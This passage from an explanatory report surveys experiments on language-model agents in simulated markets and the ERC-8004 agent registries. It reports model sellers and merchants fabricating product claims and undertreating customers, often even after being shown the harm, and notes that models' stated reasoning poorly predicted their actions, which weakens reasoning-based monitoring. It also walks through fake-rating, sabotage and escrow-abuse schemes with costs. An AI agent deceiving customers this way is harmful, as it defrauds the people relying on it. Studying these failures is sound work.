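Yang and colleagues interpret this as honesty out of self-interest, since the note never mentions honesty. To check that the models were not just reacting to extra text, the researchers gave other merchants a neutral note of similar length at the same moments, and it had no effect. But only the real note included an instruction to undo a change, so merchants could have cut their false claims just by following it. Giving the real note to merchants whose sales had not fallen would help separate obedience from self-interest.

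The tolerance protected honest merchants as the researchers intended. They kept all their sales with it and 89 percent without it. A dishonest merchant could exploit the tolerance by keeping its fabrications below 7.5 percent. When the researchers told models to try this, the models fabricated between 47 and 77 percent of their added features and lost their ratings.

### Experts and customers

In some trades, the seller also decides what the customer needs. A mechanic can recommend an expensive repair when a cheap one would do, or charge for the expensive one and carry out the cheap one. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates such a market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

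Each market has four experts and four customers. In each round, a customer has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the expert knows which. The big treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while the small treatment costs 2 and solves only the small one. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stays away receives 1.6. Experts set their own prices. All agents know that the market lasts 16 rounds.

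In half of the markets, customers can recognise each expert between rounds. They remember their own dealings but do not see other customers' experiences, so experts can build a reputation but have no public rating. Each row of the table covers 15 markets, with income totalled over all 16 rounds. Undertreatment means giving the small treatment for a big problem.

| Instruction to experts | Can customers recognise experts? | Undertreatment | Customers' income | Experts' income |
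|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 99.8% | 103 | 131 |
| None | Yes | 86.7% | 184 | 139 |
| Maximise own payoff | No | 100% | 160 | 84 |
| Maximise own payoff | Yes | 100% | 55 | 100 |

When customers could recognise experts who were maximising their own payoff, they kept coming back even though they earned only about half of the 102 they would have earned by staying away throughout. In the human experiment that Erlei and Meub use for comparison, undertreatment fell from 73 to 64 percent when customers could recognise experts.

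Erlei and Meub attribute this to the model customers choosing mainly by price. An expert that cheated did not lose customers as long as it kept its price low, and chosen experts served an average of about three of the four customers. Recognition therefore had little value to an expert, even though the market's rules allowed customers to use it.

Choosing by price also removed the premium that Klein and Leffler think is necessary for honesty. Without any instruction, experts received about 4.6 per customer. An expert that always gave the right treatment at that price would earn only 0.6 per customer, because its average cost would be 4. Undertreating a customer with a big problem saves 4. Even if that customer then left for good, honesty would be worthwhile only if β were at least 4/4.6, or about 0.87, compared with 1/3 in the running example. The incentive to be honest is weaker still in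 a game with a known last round.

Undertreatment was already so common that the approaching end of the market made little difference. Among identifiable experts given no instruction, the intention to undertreat rose by about 0.4 percentage points per round. Experts also planned to cheat in single-round markets, so the prospect of 15 more rounds hardly affected their honesty.

The instructions mattered far more. Experts told to care only about fairness, or only about the total payoff, almost never undertreated anyone. But those told to maximise the total payoff set their prices so low that they lost money, so an operator that wants a profit would be unlikely to choose that instruction.

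### Human buyers and groups of false sellers

Language-model buyers may overlook things that would put a person off. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports a marketplace experiment with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of product sales. AI agents deceived buyers, but did so less when sellers backed their claims with money. According to Lei and colleagues, the model sellers misled human buyers when only ratings restrained them, and these staked claims, or warrants, also raised honest sellers' profits.

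These two studies agree, so the warrant result is less likely to depend on gullible model buyers. They are not fully independent, because Swapneel Mehta worked on both and TruthMarketTwin copies the earlier warrant design.

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested how well model buyers use ratings. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest party secretly controls three, six or nine of the sellers and always passes off cars in poor condition as better ones. A seller's rating is the share of positive votes among its last ten. When the rating of a seller it controls drops below 30 percent, the dishonest party replaces that seller with a new identity that starts at 80 percent.

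These Sybil identities took less than 5 percent of the market's revenue when they made up three of the twelve sellers, and between 10 and 17 percent when they made up nine, so buyers were avoiding many of the bad offers. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while the Sybils averaged 40 to 50 percent, but buyers did not use this gap consistently. Buyers also became more cautious in general, and purchases fell from about ten per round to six as the number of Sybils rose from three to nine.

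With six false sellers, advising buyers running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check prices and ratings against the description cut the false sellers' revenue by about 30 percent. With nine false sellers, buyers running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made more bad purchases than those running on Gemini. The researchers programmed the false sellers to cheat, so the experiment does not show how a seller would respond to the value of its own rating.

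### Why the rates of cheating differ

False sales made up about 13 percent of sales in TruthMarketTwin, while experts without any instruction undertreated nearly every customer with a big problem. The two studies used different models, but the gap may also reflect how much sellers could earn honestly. A seller in TruthMarketTwin could always earn 4 by being honest because the marketplace protected its price, whereas competition among the experts had removed that margin. This explanation is a guess, because neither study varied the price while keeping everything else the same.

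The studies' results also differ on whether a threat is enough to deter cheating. GPT-4o cheated less when warrants were available, although no deposit appears to have changed hands. The merchants of Yang and colleagues lost sales and kept fabricating. This may be because the instructions in TruthMarketTwin stated the loss in numbers before the seller acted, whereas the merchants had to work out for themselves why their sales had fallen. But fabrication stayed near 50 percent even when Yang and colleagues explained in every round how false claims, complaints and sales were linked.

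In both studies, what models wrote was a poor guide to what they did. GPT-4o said it would cheat in a last round but mostly did not. Merchants that had read the explanation often wrote that they should withdraw a harmful claim, then kept fabricating. An operator or marketplace that monitors agents' stated reasoning could therefore raise a false alarm in one market and miss cheating in another.

The most consistent finding is that language-model buyers made limited use of ratings. They bought everything in TruthMarketTwin, followed the lowest price in the market for experts, and used ratings only partly in the used-car market. Ratings reliably affected the merchants' sales because Yang and colleagues built that effect into the simulation. A rating gives a seller a reason to be honest, or to cheat, only if buyers act on it.

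### A simulation that could settle the question

None of these five studies reports the effect of changing only the value of a rating. Lei and colleagues plan a follow-up in which buyers have less money, so that sellers have to compete for them. That would give ratings some value, but the researchers would not know how much, because it would depend on how the model buyers behaved.

A cleaner test would use programmed buyers that buy from any seller until its first false sale, and never again. The experimenter would give each seller a high or low rating at random, and a high rating would bring orders for five units instead of one. The ratings must be random because sellers that earn a high rating may already be more honest than the others.

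With the payoffs of the running example, the theory makes a definite prediction for each case, assuming the seller maximises its total profit and knows the chance of another round.

| Current order | Later orders | Chance of another round | One-time gain | Continuation value | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 unit each | 50% | 2 | 4 | Honest |
| 5 units | 1 unit each | 50% | 10 | 4 | Cheats |
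| 5 units | 5 units each | 50% | 10 | 20 | Honest |
| 5 units | 1 unit each | 80% | 10 | 16 | Honest |
| 5 units | None (announced last round) | 0% | 10 | 0 | Cheats |

The second and third rows separate two effects of a good rating. The seller can take the same amount today in both, but only in the third does its rating keep bringing large orders. A model that cheats equally often in both is responding to the size of the current order and not to the prospect of future ones. A model that cheats only in the last row responds to the final round but not to a single large order. A model that stays honest in every row is giving up profit, and the experimenter could then raise the order size to see whether it eventually cheats.

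Each case should also have a version where the seller can return under a new name for free, which removes most of the continuation value. The experimenter should count false deliveries and not ask the seller about its plans during the game, because the question could suggest the idea of cheating. The test should use several sets of seller instructions, including one that doesn't mention profit, and models from several developers.

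Five runs per case would not be enough. False sales in TruthMarketTwin varied so much between runs that an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of a quarter would require about 55 runs of each version. A market with programmed buyers might vary less and need fewer runs.

The experimenter could then replace the programmed buyers with language models. If sellers cheated more after the switch, the cause would be how the model buyers read ratings, since the sellers and their payoffs would be unchanged.

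## Live registries where AI agents are rated

Since January 2026, anyone has been able to list an AI agent in a public registry and rate other people's agents there, with no marketplace company in charge. The registry follows ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It also runs smart contracts, programs that can hold money and release it under fixed rules. In a guide, Singh (2026) credits the proposal to people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase.

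### Identity, feedback and validation

ERC-8004 has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent and how to reach it. The Reputation Registry stores feedback. The Validation Registry is for independent checks, such as someone repeating the job with a deposit at risk. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working Validation Registry on the main networks up to 13 May 2026, so customers had only the other two.

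A feedback record contains a number, two optional labels and sometimes a link to a file with more detail, such as proof of payment. Reviewers can revoke their feedback, which removes it from the average but leaves it visible. A seller could still pay an unhappy customer to revoke a bad rating, but unlike the sellers in Pei's model, it could not hide that the rating had existed.

The rules about who may rate agents have loosened. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required both sides to register and the seller to authorise the customer's feedback in advance. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site let unregistered customers rate, but still required the seller's signature and a score from 0 to 100. The version in use requires neither. According to Xiong and colleagues, any account can rate an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators.

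Requiring the seller's signature keeps strangers from posting ratings, but a seller planning to cheat can refuse to sign. The requirement also does little against Sybil identities, because a seller can authorise its own secret accounts. Dropping the requirement allowed cheated customers to post ratings, but also allowed everyone else to.

An agent's owner can sell its token, and the ratings go with it. The ledger records the transfer, so customers who check can see that the owner has changed, but they cannot see when an operator connects a cheaper model to the same web address.

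### One job from hiring to rating

Suppose the firm from the first section needs another Portuguese contract translated. Its agent searches the Identity Registry, reads the files of several translation agents, looks up the feedback on them and picks one. It can then pay directly or through escrow, where a third party or a program holds the money until the job is done.

Direct payments can use a protocol called x402. The firm's agent requests the translation and receives a price. It then repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and a company called a facilitator checks the signature and submits the payment. The money, usually in a digital dollar called USDC, goes straight to the translation agent. The protocol doesn't make payment depend on the quality of the work, so the translation agent can return gibberish and keep the money. The firm's agent can post a bad rating, but the translation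 agent's operator can move the money, abandon the identity and register another.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes an escrow smart contract with three roles: a client, a provider and an evaluator. The client names the evaluator when creating the job and pays the agreed price into the contract. The provider submits a reference to the finished work. If the evaluator approves, the contract pays the provider. If the evaluator rejects the work or does nothing before the deadline, the client can get the money back.

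| How the customer pays | When the agent is paid | How the agent could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Directly by x402 | At once | Deliver nothing, or poor work |
| Escrow with an independent evaluator | After approval | Hide defects from the evaluator, or collude with it |
| Escrow with the customer as evaluator | After the customer approves | Hide defects from the customer |
| Escrow with capital paid in advance | Capital at the start, fee after approval | Keep the capital |

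Escrow prevents the simplest fraud, taking the money and delivering nothing, but both sides must then trust the evaluator. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject anything, and their standard provides no appeal. If the customer is also the evaluator, it can read the translation, let the deadline pass and take its money back.

The standard's example code can pay the evaluator a share of the price, but only if the evaluator approves the work. An evaluator that rejects a bad translation earns nothing for checking it, so it has a reason to approve.

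In the *ERC-8183* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a developer describes testing an evaluator that used three language models to judge a piece of work. Two accepted it and one did not, so the evaluator rejected it. Suppose approval requires all three models to accept, and each wrongly rejects good work 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. An honest provider would then lose its payment on 27 percent of jobs. If each model wrongly accepts bad work 20 percent of the time, only 0.8 percent of bad work would be approved, but this share could be much higher if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

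Another participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion suggests choosing evaluators at random from those who have put down a deposit. The client then can't pick a friendly evaluator, and a corrupt one loses its deposit. The deposit deters bribery only if the expected loss is larger than the bribe.

The last row of the table comes from an optional extension for jobs where the agent needs the customer's money to do the work, such as exchanging one digital currency for another. Suppose a customer offers a $10 fee to have $10,000 exchanged. The escrow contract holds the $10, but the extension sends the $10,000 to the agent at the start. If the agent never submits anything, the customer gets back only the $10. If the agent deposits the exchanged money and the evaluator rejects the job, the extension returns that deposit to the agent, which has already received the customer's $10,000.

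An agent that expects one such job per period, and would lose all later jobs by cheating, stays honest only if 10/(1 − β) is at least 10,000. This requires a β of at least 0.999, compared with 1/3 in the running example.

After the job, the firm's agent can post its rating. The escrow contract can also post the result automatically, which Crapis and colleagues recommend. Such ratings would at least refer to real jobs.

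### Mostly empty registrations

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum and on two compatible blockchains with cheaper transactions, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. The three chains had 173,473 registered agents, but only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BSC and 15 percent on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service. The researchers classified agents by what their files declared, so some of these services may not work.

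On Ethereum, 53 percent of agents had no file. Almost half of registrations there came from transactions that created several identities at once, up to 182. Some of this bulk registration is legitimate, since platforms register identities and pass them on to their users.

*From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) found a similar pattern among the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum. By 9 April, 67 had declared a service and 628 had received feedback. One client had written 645 of the 980 feedback records. Only 18 agents had feedback from more than one client, so each of the other 610 was rated by a single client.

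Agents that nobody could have hired through the registry also received ratings. In Xiong and colleagues' data, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had no file listing how customers could reach them.

### What the average score measures

A customer's program selects which reviewers and labels to include, and the Reputation Registry's contract returns the average, so an agent has no single rating in the registry.

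Some reviewers use the number field for a score out of 5 or 100, while others use it for a 1 meaning "reachable" or an amount of revenue. An agent with a quality score of 95 and a 1 for being reachable averages 48, although both records are favourable. Averaging only the records with one label does not always help, because some reviewers use different scales for the same label. Among agents registered on two chains, Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the average scores on each chain.

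The lack of limits also makes the average easy to manipulate. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. If the registry limited scores to between 0 and 100, an attacker would need k top ratings to raise an average m, based on n ratings, to a target t:

k = n(t − m)/(100 − t), rounded up.

An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten more averaging 100 to reach 90. The median agent on each chain needs only one because most agents have very few ratings. Posting a rating costs about 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.4 cents on BSC and 0.3 cents on Base.

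Customers could use the median rating, which one extreme rating cannot move far, but it does not help if most reviewers are fake.

### Reviewers with a common funder

A new account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees. To find Sybil reviewers, Xiong and colleagues looked up who first sent currency to each reviewer's account, then who had first funded that sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding traced back to the same source, even if the reviewers were on different blockchains. They ignored funding from smart contracts, since many unrelated people may use the same contract.

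The last two rows of the table are calculated from their figures.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Flagged share of reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Flagged share of ratings | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no unflagged ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
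| Ratings per flagged reviewer | about 3 | about 630 | about 41 |
| Ratings per other reviewer | about 11 | about 35 | about 32 |

Accounts funded from the same source may still belong to different people. Two strangers who buy currency from the same exchange may receive it from the same account, and Xiong and colleagues do not say that they excluded exchanges. A platform that creates and funds accounts for its customers would also make those customers look like one reviewer. Tracing the money back through several accounts makes such mistakes more likely, because a longer chain is more likely to reach an exchange.

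The Ethereum figures are the most doubtful. Flagged reviewers there wrote fewer ratings each than the others did, though one would expect accounts created for mass rating to write more. Among rated agents with a declared service, 81 percent had flagged ratings. Where an agent also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised its score by a median of 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues suspect that attackers promote the agents most likely to attract customers. But satisfied customers would also give high ratings to agents that offer a service.

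The payment evidence is ambiguous too. On Base, 669 ratings cite the reference number of an x402 payment, and the researchers traced these references to transfers. All but one of the transfers went to the escrow contract of the Agent Commerce Protocol, a separate marketplace where agents take on jobs. Only 57 of all the ratings with a claimed proof of payment were not flagged, so at least 612 of the 669 were. A genuine customer would leave the same evidence as an operator who hired its own agent or copied someone else's reference number.

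On BSC and Base, the reviewers' behaviour gives stronger evidence of common control. One group of 20 accounts on BSC wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain, and 73 percent of the group's ratings were exactly 70. On its busiest day, the group posted more than four ratings a minute. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts then made no more transactions. The main method can flag innocent people, and it can also miss groups like this one because it ignores contract funding.

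Common control does not prove that the ratings were meant to promote anyone. On BSC, the flagged ratings lowered the scores of agents that also had other ratings by a median of 9.1 points. This could be sabotage, but it could also come from an automated monitoring service that posts low scores from several accounts. Either way, the ratings are a problem for customers, because accounts under one operator do not provide independent opinions.

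### Whether agents are rating agents

In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, posted on the forum ethresear.ch, OB-David examined who gave feedback on Ethereum between 29 January and 9 June 2026 and found that most of it came from ordinary accounts. Little of it was traceable to agents rating other agents. About 95 percent of agents had no feedback from any client.

An ordinary account is controlled with a private key rather than by a smart contract, and the key's holder can be an AI agent. Crapis and colleagues design their payments so that an agent needs only a private key and some money. Software almost certainly controlled the accounts that rated agents on Base in identical sequences, though a simple script could do this without a language model.

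Matching reviewers to registered agents does not reliably show whether an agent or a person wrote a rating. An agent may rate from an account that is not in its registration file. The registry also initially sets an agent's payment account to its owner's, so a rating that the owner types by hand can look like one from the agent. The analysis therefore shows that ratings between identifiable agents were rare on Ethereum, but it does not show that people wrote the rest.

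Readers of the analysis said that agents may hire and assess each other without recording anything on a blockchain, and that Ethereum's high transaction costs discourage agents from keeping such records there. OB-David agreed that Ethereum may not be the most representative place to look.

### When a good rating removes protection

The rating can also determine how much an agent is paid in advance. *SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026) proposes a score from 0 to 1,000 for agents in online marketplaces. The share of the price held in escrow is 1 − (score / 1,250), but never less than 25 percent. On a $1,000 job, an agent with a score of 0 gets nothing in advance, one with 700 gets $560 and one with 1,000 gets $750.

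This pays honest agents sooner, but it also means that a rising score increases what an agent can take from each job, on top of any extra business the score attracts. In Gatta and colleagues' model, by contrast, an agent with more business has to deposit a larger stake.

An agent can reach the maximum score with 100 successful browser tasks and 50 completed payments in 90 days. The formula counts payments regardless of size, so the 50 jobs could be worth a dollar each. If the agent then accepted a $10,000 job, it would receive $7,500 before delivering.

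If customers disputed one job after the agent's 50 successful ones, its score would fall only from 1,000 to 988, and the escrow share would stay at 25 percent until the sixth disputed job. The agent could cheat on five large jobs and take three quarters of the price of each without raising its escrow share, unless the marketplace suspended it or recovered the money through its dispute procedure.

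Stone's list of known attacks includes small trades made to inflate the score and trades with buyers that the agent controls. The draft refers readers to a later section for a full treatment, but that section covers a different topic. The draft is one company's proposal and expired in September 2026. It describes how a developer thought ratings should affect payments and does not report how any market used them.

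Crapis and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which the escrow contract requires extra safeguards for agents with low ratings. An operator with false ratings could avoid these safeguards.

### The conditions for rating exploitation

In Gatta and colleagues' model, exploiting a rating is profitable if the rating attracts business, the agent can take enough at once and starting again is cheap. Cheating is more attractive when the end of trading is foreseeable, and customers have to find the ratings persuasive. The table compares these conditions with the evidence from ERC-8004.

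| Condition | Evidence | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The rating brings business | OB-David found better adjusted ratings among more active agents, but activity may bring ratings instead of the reverse | Unknown |
| There is enough to seize | Xiong and colleagues could trace a median of $0.70 in payments per paid agent on Base | Rarely, on the payments they could trace |
| Re-entry is cheap | Registration requires no deposit, and one transaction can create many identities | Yes |
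| The end is foreseeable | An operator can choose when to leave without telling customers, but these studies do not measure departures | Possible, but unmeasured |
| The ratings are informative | At least 98.7% of ratings on each chain have neither proof of payment nor a link to a task | Mostly not |

The first condition is the hardest to judge, because none of this evidence shows what a customer would have done if an agent's rating had been different. Public payment records could help. A researcher could compare an agent's income before and after new ratings appear, or offer the same service under two identities with different rating histories. But payments are difficult to connect to ratings. In the escrow jobs that Xiong and colleagues examined, none of the accounts that received money matched a payment account declared in the registry.

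This difficulty also affects the second condition, because the $0.70 median excludes all escrow payments and any payment to an account that several agents share. The mean was $16.74, so a few agents received much more than the median. A single job could also put a large amount at risk, as with the $10,000 exchange. The median suggests that the typical paid agent is not yet worth exploiting, but it does not rule out large thefts.

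Cheats can return under a new name especially easily on Ethereum because about 95 percent of registered agents there have no ratings, so a returning cheat looks like most other agents. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a returning cheat is at a disadvantage because established players treat newcomers worse. But customers on Ethereum who refused all unrated agents would also refuse almost every honest newcomer.

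An escrow job has a deadline, but the registry does not record whether the operator plans to keep using the identity afterwards.

Some of these ratings may be genuine even without proof. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 uses, but others could have paid another way or received a free service. Customers cannot tell those reviewers' ratings from invented ones.

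These studies count registrations, ratings and payments but do not check whether agents delivered what they promised. They therefore cannot show whether any agent has built up a good rating and then cheated the customers who relied on it. Xiong and colleagues leave the question of financial harm to later research. Blockchain records alone could not answer it, because a payment looks the same whether the customer received a good translation or an empty file.

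### Cheap ratings and trusting buyers

An agent can exploit its rating only if customers value that rating. If customers know that ten perfect ratings cost less than three cents on Base, they should ignore such ratings. An agent that has them then gets no extra orders, so it can gain no more by cheating than an unrated agent can, and it loses nothing if its rating falls.

That argument depends on every customer knowing how little the ratings cost. Some will take an average of 100 as evidence of good service, and so will agents instructed to choose the highest score. Suppose the amounts in the running example are dollars and one dishonest sale earns the seller $6. Ten false ratings at 0.27 cents each cost 2.7 cents, so they pay for themselves if they win one extra order for every 222 customers who see them. Even if a deceived customer brings in only $0.70, one extra order for every 26 customers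 is enough.

A seller that buys its ratings can cheat its first real customer, whereas the agent in Gatta and colleagues' model has to earn its rating first. The seller also has no valuable record to lose, so the prospect of future business does not deter it.

Requiring proof of payment would make false ratings only slightly more expensive if the seller can pay itself. With direct payments, the money returns to the seller, which loses only the transaction costs. If the marketplace charges a 5 percent fee, a seller that hires itself for a $100 job loses $5 to get the rating. The fee is optional in ERC-8183.

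Xiong and colleagues also recommend limiting the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder. This would reduce the weight of the large groups on BSC and Base. But if the funder were an exchange, thousands of unrelated customers would together count as little more than one reviewer. A marketplace using this rule would have to identify exchanges and exempt them, and Sybil operators could then fund their accounts through those exchanges.

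False ratings also weaken honest sellers' incentive to stay honest. If customers cannot tell an earned record from a bought one, they will not pay more for the earned one, so its owner loses less by cheating.

Sabotage has a similar effect. Where customers rely on the plain average, a competitor can destroy a good rating with a single extreme score. With a β of 0.95 and the baseline fees in Gatta and colleagues' model, an agent stays honest even at full volume. If each period brings a 5 percent chance that somebody ruins its rating and ends its trade, its effective β falls to about 0.90. At full volume, honest work is then worth about 0.62 and cheating about 0.66, so the risk of sabotage alone gives the agent a reason to cheat before its rating is ruined.
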